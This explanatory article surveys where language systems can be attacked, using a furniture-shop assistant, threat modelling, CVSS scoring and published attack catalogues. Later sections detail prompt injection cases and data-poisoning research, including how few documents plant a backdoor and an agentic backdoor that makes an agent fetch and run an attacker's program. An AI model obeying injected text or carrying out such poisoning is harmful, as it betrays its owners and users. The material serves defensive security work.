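# Security entry points in language systems and how identifying them guides safer design

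## How a language system is built and where attackers can reach it

A language system is software that uses a statistical model to turn text into a label, a translation, an answer or sometimes an action such as sending an email. Spam filters, chatbots and coding assistants are examples. Most of the text they handle comes from people the developer has never met, and a few of those people want to make the system fail, leak information or work for them instead of its owner. To defend the system, the developer first has to know where attackers can reach it.

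Security engineers call such a place an entry point, an idea much older than language models. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, defines entry points as the interfaces through which an attacker can interact with an application or supply it with data. In its example of a college library's website, the entry points are the main page, the login page, the login function behind it and the search page, each with a list of who may use it. OWASP lists the places where data leaves separately, as exit points. In a language system the two are hard to separate, because the model's output at one step often becomes its input at the next. For a language system, then, an entry point is any place where someone outside the developer's control can put something into the system or get something out of it.

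A system's entry points together make up its attack surface. The glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. A trust boundary is a line that data crosses when it passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example, and warns that developers may have to treat data crossing such a line as untrusted and check or block it.

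### An older system with one job

Until a few years ago, the typical language system did a single task. For example, a spam filter separates spam from other email, and a sentiment classifier marks a product review as positive or negative. *Robust Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the usual pipeline. A preprocessing step cleans up the raw text, an embedding step turns it into numbers, and a model computes the result from those numbers. The developer must first train the model, usually on examples that people have labelled.

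An outsider can reach a spam filter in only a few ways. A spammer can write the message. If the filter keeps learning from users' "report spam" clicks, a spammer with a few accounts can also supply training examples. The spammer can also watch which messages get through, which reveals a little about the filter. The classic attack is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model makes a mistake but a person still reads it the same way. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) gives the example of "cat" written as "c at".

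A successful attack produces a wrong label, and the harm depends on how the label is used. A junk email that reaches the inbox is a nuisance. The 2022 survey also mentions models that help decide on loans, where one wrong label is worth a substantial amount of money.

### Following the text through a present-day assistant

Current assistants can answer questions on almost anything, look up documents and use other software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the model and its prompts, document stores, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators as one system. Text passes through this system in roughly the following order.

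The developer of a large language model first collects web pages, books, forum posts, computer code and much else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on attacks, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Nobody can read that much text, and anyone who can publish a web page may be contributing to it.

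In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this text through small adjustments to its parameters. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet at following requests. Most organisations cannot afford pretraining, so they build on someone else's model. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that these organisations often cannot tell what the model learned from or who has adjusted it since.

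Later training turns the base model into an assistant. In the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, people first wrote ideal answers for the model to train on. Then people compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned from the comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the main model answered more requests and was adjusted to favour answers the second model scored highly. The writers and raters are outsiders too, because what they submit shapes the model. Ordinary users may also shape it. Debar and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy at the end of 2024, under which the company "may use your content to train our models" unless the user opts out.

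The finished model is then packaged as a set of files containing the parameters, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), and often some code that loads the rest. Developers share these files on public hubs, along with adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. Anyone who prepares or alters a file can reach every system that later loads it.

To deploy a model, an organisation installs it or rents access to it over the internet, and builds an application around it. The application's developer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions in plain language, and connects the model to documents and tools.

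When a user sends a request, the application assembles the context window, which is all the text the model is given to produce its answer. The system prompt goes in first, followed by the conversation so far. Many applications also use retrieval, which looks up documents that seem relevant and adds them to the context window. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks a financial assistant for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020. The application fetches an announcement and a financial report, and the model answers from them. Whoever wrote those two documents has supplied part of the model's input without using the assistant.

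The model writes its answer one token at a time. The answer may go to a person, fill part of a web page, or become a command that other software runs without anyone checking it.

The last stage is action. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as those for sending email or running commands. It works in a loop. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes again. Each pass through the loop can therefore bring in text from another unknown source.

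The assistant has all of the spam filter's entry points, and they are larger. It also has new ones in the example answers and ratings used in later training, downloaded files, retrieved documents, tool results, any memory the application keeps between conversations, and outputs that other software acts on.

The entry points also differ in how long an attack lasts. Debar and colleagues call the effects of training-time attacks permanent, since they stay in the model, and those of attacks during use ephemeral, since they end with the session. Some attacks during use have longer effects, however. A conversation can permanently change the model if the developer later trains on it, and a false entry in an assistant's memory outlasts the session even though the model itself has not changed.

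### Two unusual properties

Ordinary software also has suppliers, users and downloads. Language systems differ from it in two ways that matter throughout their security.

Training turns other people's text into behaviour. In a conventional program, somebody wrote each rule, and a reviewer can find the line and read it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters learned from text by countless authors. If the model does something odd when a certain phrase appears, no line of code explains it, and tracing the behaviour back to the documents that caused it is hard. Debar and colleagues regard inspecting or curating web data at this scale as impractical. They also note that an attacker's share of the data will usually be small, which makes it difficult to ruin the model as a whole, though an attack on one narrow subject remains feasible.

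The other is that instructions and data share one context window, and nothing enforces a separation between them. Older systems had the same kind of problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A new design, standard by the 1980s, fixed this by sending the signals over a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command in SQL, the language of database queries.

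Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw in language models to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a database treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can send them separately and the database will never run the data. A language model makes no such distinction. It receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give the owner's instructions priority, but in David C's view the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so the problem may never go away completely. His argument is based on how the models work, and measurements are needed to show how much marking and training reduce the risk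 in practice.

### Names for the attacks

Several common attacks exploit these two properties. Data poisoning exploits the first. The attacker plants or alters training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor.

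Prompt injection exploits the second. An attacker writes text that the model treats as instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the system fetches, in which case the attacker needs no access to the system. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance by writing something it would normally refuse to write. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks by the system's main user, while Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be one kind of prompt injection, or the aim of one. The useful difference is that a jailbreak makes the model produce something its developer forbade, while a prompt injection may make it do something permitted, such as forwarding a file, on the wrong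 person's orders.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its goal. The two rates can differ widely. If a tester writes 100 hostile emails, sends each one ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts work, the rate per attempt is 5%. The share of emails that worked at least once could be anywhere from 5%, if five emails worked every time, to 50%, if 50 emails worked once each.

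### What security protects, and how it differs from reliability

Security specialists traditionally classify harm by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. It fails when a user gets an assistant to print the full text of a document it was only supposed to summarise. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended, and an attacker violates it by making the assistant summarise a report wrongly. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. Flooding an assistant with very long inputs can slow it down for everybody, or run up a bill that forces the owner to switch it off. Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as another category for generative models, because a jailbreak may produce something harmful without violating any of the three goals.

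Reliability differs from security. A reliable system works despite ordinary variation, such as typing errors, dialect, odd formatting and unexpected questions, while a secure system holds up against someone trying to make it fail. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Language models sometimes invent facts, which is normally a failure of reliability, with no adversary involved.

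Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit or that an accident can trigger, so the same weakness can cause harm with or without an attacker. A filter that fails to recognise "c at" as "cat" will fail whether a spammer added the space deliberately or a customer typed it by mistake. The shared context window can also cause harm without an attack. If a colleague's email ends with a request to forward it to the whole department, an assistant asked only to summarise the email might forward it.

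Accidental errors and deliberate attacks differ in how often they trigger a weakness. The 2022 survey describes WildNLP, a framework that tests models on text with misspellings and keyboard errors. Its results showed that high performance on standard tests did not guarantee robustness to such noise. Even passing WildNLP would show only how a model handles errors that occur by chance. If one phrasing in ten thousand makes an assistant fail, an attacker who finds it can send it every time, while ordinary users will use it only occasionally.

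### The furniture shop's assistant

To illustrate the entry points, suppose a furniture shop wants a customer service assistant. Its developer downloads a model from a public hub, trains it further on two years of service emails, writes a system prompt and connects it to the shop's files. For each incoming email, the assistant looks up whatever seems relevant, writes a reply and issues a refund if the returns policy allows it. It also saves a short note on each customer for next time.

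| What the assistant draws on | What it contains | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | General language ability and habits of answering | The company that trained it; whoever handled the files; the authors of its training text |
| Further training examples | Old emails with the replies to them | Staff, and the customers they were answering |
| System prompt | Rules on tone, returns and refunds | The shop's developer |
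| Incoming emails | Questions, complaints, attachments | Anyone who has the shop's address |
| Shop documents | Returns policy, product sheets | Staff, and manufacturers whose product text the staff paste in |
| Order records | Items, prices, addresses, delivery notes | The shop's order software; customers fill in the address and the delivery note |
| Customer notes | Summaries of earlier exchanges | The assistant, working from what customers wrote |

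Text and money also leave the system. Replies go to whoever sent the email. Refunds go out through a payment tool, which in this first version accepts the assistant's refund request for any order without staff approval. A summary of each case appears on an internal web page that the staff keep open during the day.

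## How entry points are identified and catalogued

Security engineers find entry points through threat modelling, a planned search for ways someone could attack a system. A team usually does this on paper, before building anything. The team diagrams how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries. Wherever data crosses a boundary, the team asks who can write there and what they could gain. It then works through a standard list of threat types and ranks the risks it has found.

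### Drawing the shop's assistant

A data-flow diagram shows people and outside systems, the programs that process data, the stores that hold it, and arrows for data moving between them. In the furniture shop's diagram, the main line runs from the customer to the mailbox and then to the application. The application adds shop documents, order records and the customer's notes, and sends the whole context window to the model. Four arrows leaving the model show the reply, the refund request, the new customer note and the summary on the staff page. A separate branch shows the downloaded model and the old emails used for training. This branch is easy to leave out because nothing moves along it after launch.

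The analyst has to follow each arrow in the diagram back to the person who wrote the text. Emails and model files cross the obvious trust boundary, which runs around the shop's own computers. A delivery note in the order database is already inside that boundary and looks like the shop's data, but a customer may have typed it months ago.

Another boundary, inside the context window, separates the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content. It is one of five trust boundaries that Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) mark in rented model services in *From Models to Services*. The model does not enforce this boundary, so the shop can draw it on the diagram but has to put the checks elsewhere. The shop's first version does not check refund requests at all, and one place to add a check is where the model's output reaches a tool. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha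 (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted generator of code and validating its output before anything runs it.

If the shop rented its model, it would need to mark one more boundary. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who rents a model hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how much text it processed.

At each crossing, the question "who can write here?" needs a specific answer, such as "anyone who has ever placed an order". Dehghantanha's list of adversaries is a useful check because it includes insiders and compromised outside services, both of which the shop would normally trust. What an attacker could gain depends on what lies beyond the crossing. For example, a hostile email can spoil a summary if the assistant only summarises, but it might produce a refund if it reaches the shop's assistant.

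### The six letters of STRIDE

People tend to think of the attacks they have read about and miss the others. STRIDE, a list that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is meant to prevent this. Each letter stands for a type of threat, and the analyst tries all six on every part of the diagram. For the shop, they might turn up the following:

- Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. A fraudster writes in under a real customer's name and asks about that customer's order.
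- Tampering means changing data without permission. Someone alters the returns policy in the shop's documents.
- Repudiation means denying an action when no record can settle the matter. A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has not kept the text that led the assistant to issue it.
- Information disclosure means that data reaches someone who should not have it. A reply contains another customer's address.
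- Denial of service means making the system unusable. Somebody sends thousands of very long emails.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one was not given. A customer may only ask for a refund, but gets the assistant to grant one that the policy forbids.

STRIDE predates language models and has no category for prompt injection. An analyst has to classify it by its effect, which in the shop could fall into almost any of the six categories. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) combine methods to address this in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They start with a STRIDE analysis of every element in a hospital assistant, then add attacks from two of the catalogues described below and ordinary threats such as stolen passwords. They place the results on eight boundaries and treat every flow across a boundary as a possible route for an attack.

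### The shop's inventory

For a small system, a rough ranking by ease of access and possible harm is enough. The table lists entry points from most to least urgent. It includes outputs, and for these the second column shows who can influence or receive them.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What is at stake | First defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails | Anyone with the shop's address | Refunds, other customers' data | Show the assistant only orders that the sender has proved are theirs |
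| Refund tool | The assistant, and so anyone who can steer it | Money | Have the payment software check each request against the order and the policy |
| Order records | Customers, through the address and delivery note | As for emails, but the text looks like the shop's own | Leave out delivery notes unless the question concerns delivery |
| Customer notes | The assistant, from customers' emails | False claims that last beyond one exchange | Save fixed fields, such as order number and outcome, in place of free text |
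| Shop documents | Staff, and manufacturers whose text they paste in | Wrong answers to many customers | Have a second person approve changes |
| Replies | The assistant; the sender of the email receives them | Private data, the system prompt | Keep passwords and other secrets out of the context window |
| Staff summary page | The assistant, from customers' emails | Staff accounts and browsers | Display summaries as plain text |
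| Further training examples | Staff, and customers in old emails | Lasting bad habits, memorised personal data | Remove personal data and suspicious emails before training |
| Downloaded model | Its makers, the authors of its training text, anyone who handled the files | Everything the assistant does | Download from the original publisher and verify the files |
| System prompt | The shop's developer | The rules for every reply | Restrict and log changes |

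Emails rank first because anybody can send one and a successful attack brings in money immediately. Tampering with the downloaded model could do more damage, but few attackers would go to that trouble to rob a furniture shop. The model would rank much higher for a bank. The ranking is a judgement about likely attackers, so careful analysts could disagree about the middle rows.

### Putting numbers on an attack path

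Many attacks take several steps, and a table of separate entry points does not show how the steps combine. Nagaraja and Bahsi score whole paths. For their hospital assistant, they choose three attacker goals: interfering with treatment, leaking patient records and cutting off access to them. They draw a tree for each goal, with the goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. A path has a precondition, which gives the attacker a foothold, and then an execution step that uses it.

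Each step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), version 3.1, which security teams use to rate software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors stand for how close the attacker must get (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as click a link. Conditions that make an attack easier have higher values. A simple attack over the internet that needs neither an account nor a click scores 0.85 for vector, 0.77 for complexity, and 0.85 each for privileges and user interaction. That gives E = 3.89, the maximum. A system that has not been built yet has no known flaws to score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi use the values of published flaws in other software that resemble each step.

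Steps that are easier for an attacker score higher. A path gets the highest score among its steps when the attacker can choose between them, because the attacker will pick the easiest. If the steps must be completed in sequence, the path gets the lowest score, because the attacker has to get past the hardest step.

On the prompt injection path, the attacker first needs control over what reaches the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to get it:

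- taking over a user's computer (3.89)
- stealing a user's login (2.84)
- being a malicious user with a legitimate account (2.84)
- intercepting the connection (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

The highest exploitability score is 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89, whether direct or indirect, so the path scores 3.89. Harm is counted only once, at the goal. Interfering with treatment counts as a serious loss of integrity, with a value of 0.56, and no loss of confidentiality or availability. Multiplying 0.56 by 6.42 gives an impact score of 3.60. Adding the path's 3.89 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS classes as high.

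To compare defences, the analyst changes the factors and recalculates the path's exploitability. Hardening all five entry points, with measures such as stronger logins, lowers it from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding guardrails to the injection step instead lowers it to 2.22. Doing both and requiring human approval still gives 1.62, because the hardened entry points are already more difficult to exploit than the injection step.

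The result would be different for the shop because anyone can email it. There is no foothold to harden, so that step stays at 3.89. Under the same formula, guardrails would lower the path's score to 2.22, and staff approval of refunds would lower it to 1.62. Approval does not improve the hospital's score, but the shop cannot get below 2.22 without it.

The numbers are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a guardrail turns an easy injection into a complex one, but they did not test this by attacking a working system. They also count the injection step as complex if most of the ways in are complex, which fits poorly with the idea that attackers take the easiest route. Four of the five ways in start out easy, so making any two of those complex would lower the step's score, even for an attacker who uses one of the two that remain easy.

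Most of Nagaraja and Bahsi's undefended paths also score near 7.5, whatever the attack. They attribute this to their choice of serious attacks over the internet and to the coarse steps of CVSS, which was not designed for problems such as an agent stuck in an expensive loop. They advise using the scores to compare defences on a path, and warn that two paths with equal scores may need quite different remedies.

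### What the main catalogues sort on

An analyst who has listed the entry points still needs to know how attackers use them. Several organisations publish catalogues of known attacks, each arranged differently.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, then by capability and knowledge. They name six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, such as spam filters. Training data control means adding or altering training examples. "Label limit" is a restriction under which the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. Model control means changing the model's parameters, and source code control means changing the training program or the libraries it uses. Testing data control means altering the inputs the finished model receives, and query access means sending inputs and seeing the results. These capabilities are close to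 a list of entry points, and the list also shows which attacks need more than one. For example, a backdoor usually requires control of training data to plant it and control of later inputs to trigger it.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses it like anyone else. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testing against them shows how a defence holds up in the worst case.

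The main classes of attack on generative systems are supply chain attacks (poisoned data or models), direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. An index divides these into narrower classes under the headings availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. These classes include backdoor and targeted poisoning, misaligned outputs, extraction of prompts or training data, leaks from other users' conversations, compromise of connected resources, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The March 2025 edition is still current.

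OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks risks by priority. The current edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August, has these entries:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (running up the owner's costs or exhausting the service)
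7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt and other text the user does not normally see)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical index that retrieval searches)
10. Improper output handling (other software using the output without checking it)

Some of these are causes, some are consequences and some are places, so a single attack can easily fall under three of them.

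Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 list of LLM risks relied on practitioners' judgement alone. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, OWASP has now given incident records a quarter of the weight and left the rest to a vote. It gathered 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Misinformation ranked near the top by incident count, although practitioners had placed it near the bottom. They voted prompt injection first, though incident counts alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because companies may also fail to notice or report injections.

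MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each step. Version 2026.07 of its *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen of these aims, called tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence (keeping a foothold), exfiltration (stealing data) and impact. Initial access is the tactic closest to the idea of an entry point. Each tactic is divided into techniques, the methods attackers use. This arrangement suits a security team tracing an intrusion from start to finish.

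A Japanese guide sorts by technical method. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, place eleven attack types on a diagram of a system's training and operating environments:

- model extraction, or copying a model by questioning it
- gathering information about the training data
- model poisoning
- data poisoning
- evasion, which includes adversarial examples
- energy-latency attacks, which make the model slow or expensive to run
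- prompt stealing
- prompt injection
- code injection
- adversarial fine-tuning, or further training that does harm
- Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory chips

Of the four catalogues so far, this one is the easiest to compare with a data-flow diagram, but its simplicity loses detail. Its "prompt injection" category covers six separate entries in the NIST index and merges direct with indirect injection. An inventory needs to distinguish the two because they use different entry points.

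In their June 2026 survey, Natanzi and Tang sort entry points by eight stages in a system's life: data collection, pretraining, later training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. For each stage, they give typical weaknesses, risks and types of defence. They also record the attacker's access and the method separately, because real attacks combine several named techniques. In their example, a poisoned document carries an indirect injection disguised with unusual characters, which makes the model leak its prompt and then misuse a tool.

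Suppose a manufacturer hides a sentence in a product sheet, and the sentence makes the shop's assistant refund an order. An analyst could look it up in the five catalogues as follows:

| Catalogue | Sorts mainly on | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacker's goal | Integrity, under indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP | Priority | Prompt injection, and excessive agency for the unchecked refund tool |
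| MITRE | Attacker's step | Prompt injection, and poisoning of retrieved documents |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Technical method | Prompt injection |
| Natanzi and Tang | Stage in the system's life | Retrieval and memory, then tool use |

### One name, three places

Natanzi and Tang warn that a word such as "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because attackers can poison many different things. An attacker might want the shop's assistant to tell customers that they may return furniture after two years.

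They could publish the claim on many web pages and hope the company behind the downloaded model collects them for training. This takes patience and may not work. If it does work, the shop has to retrain or replace the model, because it cannot simply delete the false claim.

They could instead get the claim into a product sheet that staff paste into the shop's documents. The claim then takes effect whenever the assistant retrieves that sheet, whichever customer is asking. Staff can remove the claim by finding and deleting the file that contains it.

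Or a customer could write that the manager had promised a two-year return period, and the assistant could save this in its note on that customer. The attacker needs only an email account. The claim affects only that customer's dealings with the shop, and deleting the note ends its effect.

A developer who reads "data poisoning" in a catalogue and responds by screening the shop's own training examples has dealt with a fourth place, but with none of these three.

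### Keeping the lists current

Catalogues go out of date quickly. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their attack types with version 4.8.0 of ATLAS, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records version 5.0.0, with 66 techniques, in September of the same year. A copy of the data from May 2026 has 101. The catalogues also overlap, and sometimes list the same attack more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that the NIST taxonomy gives model poisoning three different identifiers, and that its entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe the same attacks in terms of different goals.

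Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has begun issuing rapid reports on major incidents. MITRE also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, so a team with little time can start with the best-supported techniques. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting, and "demonstrated" and "realized" mark stronger evidence. To help with overlap, OWASP includes an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti reports that the appendix names the version of each framework, so readers can see when a link is out of date. NIST intends to revise its taxonomy but moves more slowly. In June 2025 it acknowledged an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index and left the correction for a future revision.

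Frequent updates do not help with attacks that few people study. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of rented model services and found that 44.2% concerned the model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. Only 13.3% dealt with availability and cost, accountability, or whether customers get the model they pay for. The true imbalance may be greater, because they included only a sample of the work on behaviour. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, and none covered, from the customer's side, whether the model supplied is the one paid for. A shop that relied on catalogues alone could easily miss this problem, but an analyst who drew the arrow between the shop and its provider would have to ask what could go wrong there.

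An inventory of entry points also goes out of date, but mainly when the system changes. If the shop lets its assistant book deliveries or read product reviews, the developer knows to add arrows to the diagram. But criminals may use a new attack technique long before anyone at the shop hears about it.

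## Training data: web text, example answers and human ratings

People were poisoning training data well before today's assistants existed. Spammers tried it on Gmail's filter, and in 2016 internet users did it to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. These attacks were crude. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could be far more precise and leave little for the developer to find.

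Wallace and colleagues wanted to make a sentiment classifier mark any review as positive if it mentioned a certain James Bond film. The direct method is to add negative sentences about the film to the training data and label them positive. With 50 such examples added to about 67,000 ordinary ones, the classifier got every negative test sentence about the film wrong. But a developer who noticed this could search for the title and delete the planted examples. The researchers therefore wrote a program that replaced the words in each example, one at a time, with others that should have a similar effect on training, until no words from the title remained. Fifty of these disguised examples still made the classifier mislabel 49% of those test sentences.

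Planted text changes a model's behaviour as any other training text does, through many small adjustments to the parameters. If a phrase appears almost only in planted examples, nearly every adjustment involving it moves the model toward the response the attacker wants. Ordinary examples do little to reverse this because they do not contain the phrase.

For the same reason, ordinary tests miss the backdoor. On normal sentences, the classifier's accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to guess a phrase that the attacker was free to choose.

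### Getting text into a web-sized dataset

Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add training examples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with data from the web.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to replace the images the dataset's makers saw. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets that each list hundreds of millions. In their simulated attack, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of cases.

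Carlini and colleagues' attack on text datasets used Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but training datasets take Wikipedia's text from snapshots published twice a month. Because the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, an attacker can edit an article just before its turn, and the false text stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live page. The researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. That estimate doesn't account for bans and rate limits, which would probably stop anyone from editing on that scale.

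Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training dataset. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, some of which carry comments from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a planted comment is to end up in such a dataset. They posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments in saved pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that still had them passed the filters:

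0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of web pages could therefore carry a planted comment into training, which is twice Wikipedia's share. To get 250 comments into the final dataset, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with commenting software. The real number is probably higher, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, according to Graf and colleagues' count of comment platforms, and some sites may block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. Advertisements would not work for the attacker, because ad text did not appear in the crawled pages.

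### Why 250 documents can be enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage.

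The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight set-ups in total. They trained each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times per amount, for a total of 72 models.

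Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Such gibberish does limited harm, but researchers can measure it in a base model, before any later training.

They measured it by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a model. For a text of N tokens,

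perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary openings, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

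The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. A 0.1% share would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up a share more than 20 times larger, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models. Larger datasets give attackers more places to plant text, but attackers do not seem to need to plant more of it.

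Planting 250 blog comments might not have the same effect. Graf and colleagues' planted comments were far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, averaging 37.5 words, and a quality filter might reject a page full of random tokens.

Backdoors can also fade. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The team then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The share of triggered texts in which the model switched language slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned documents. Further training on examples of answering in English brought it close to zero. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour,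 and a developer who did not know about the backdoor might not include any like them.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor from pretraining that lasted through realistic later training, which Souly and colleagues had not shown. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent issued a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. An attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

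The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models only on clean data, first with example answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with command-line tasks that a program could check.

Some of the poisoned documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, as if describing how a system works, and these worked much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches this link as a fact, which clean training on conversations does not correct.

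They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on one company's computers, so an employee's own request can set it off. The table shows results for the prose documents after all training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
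|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

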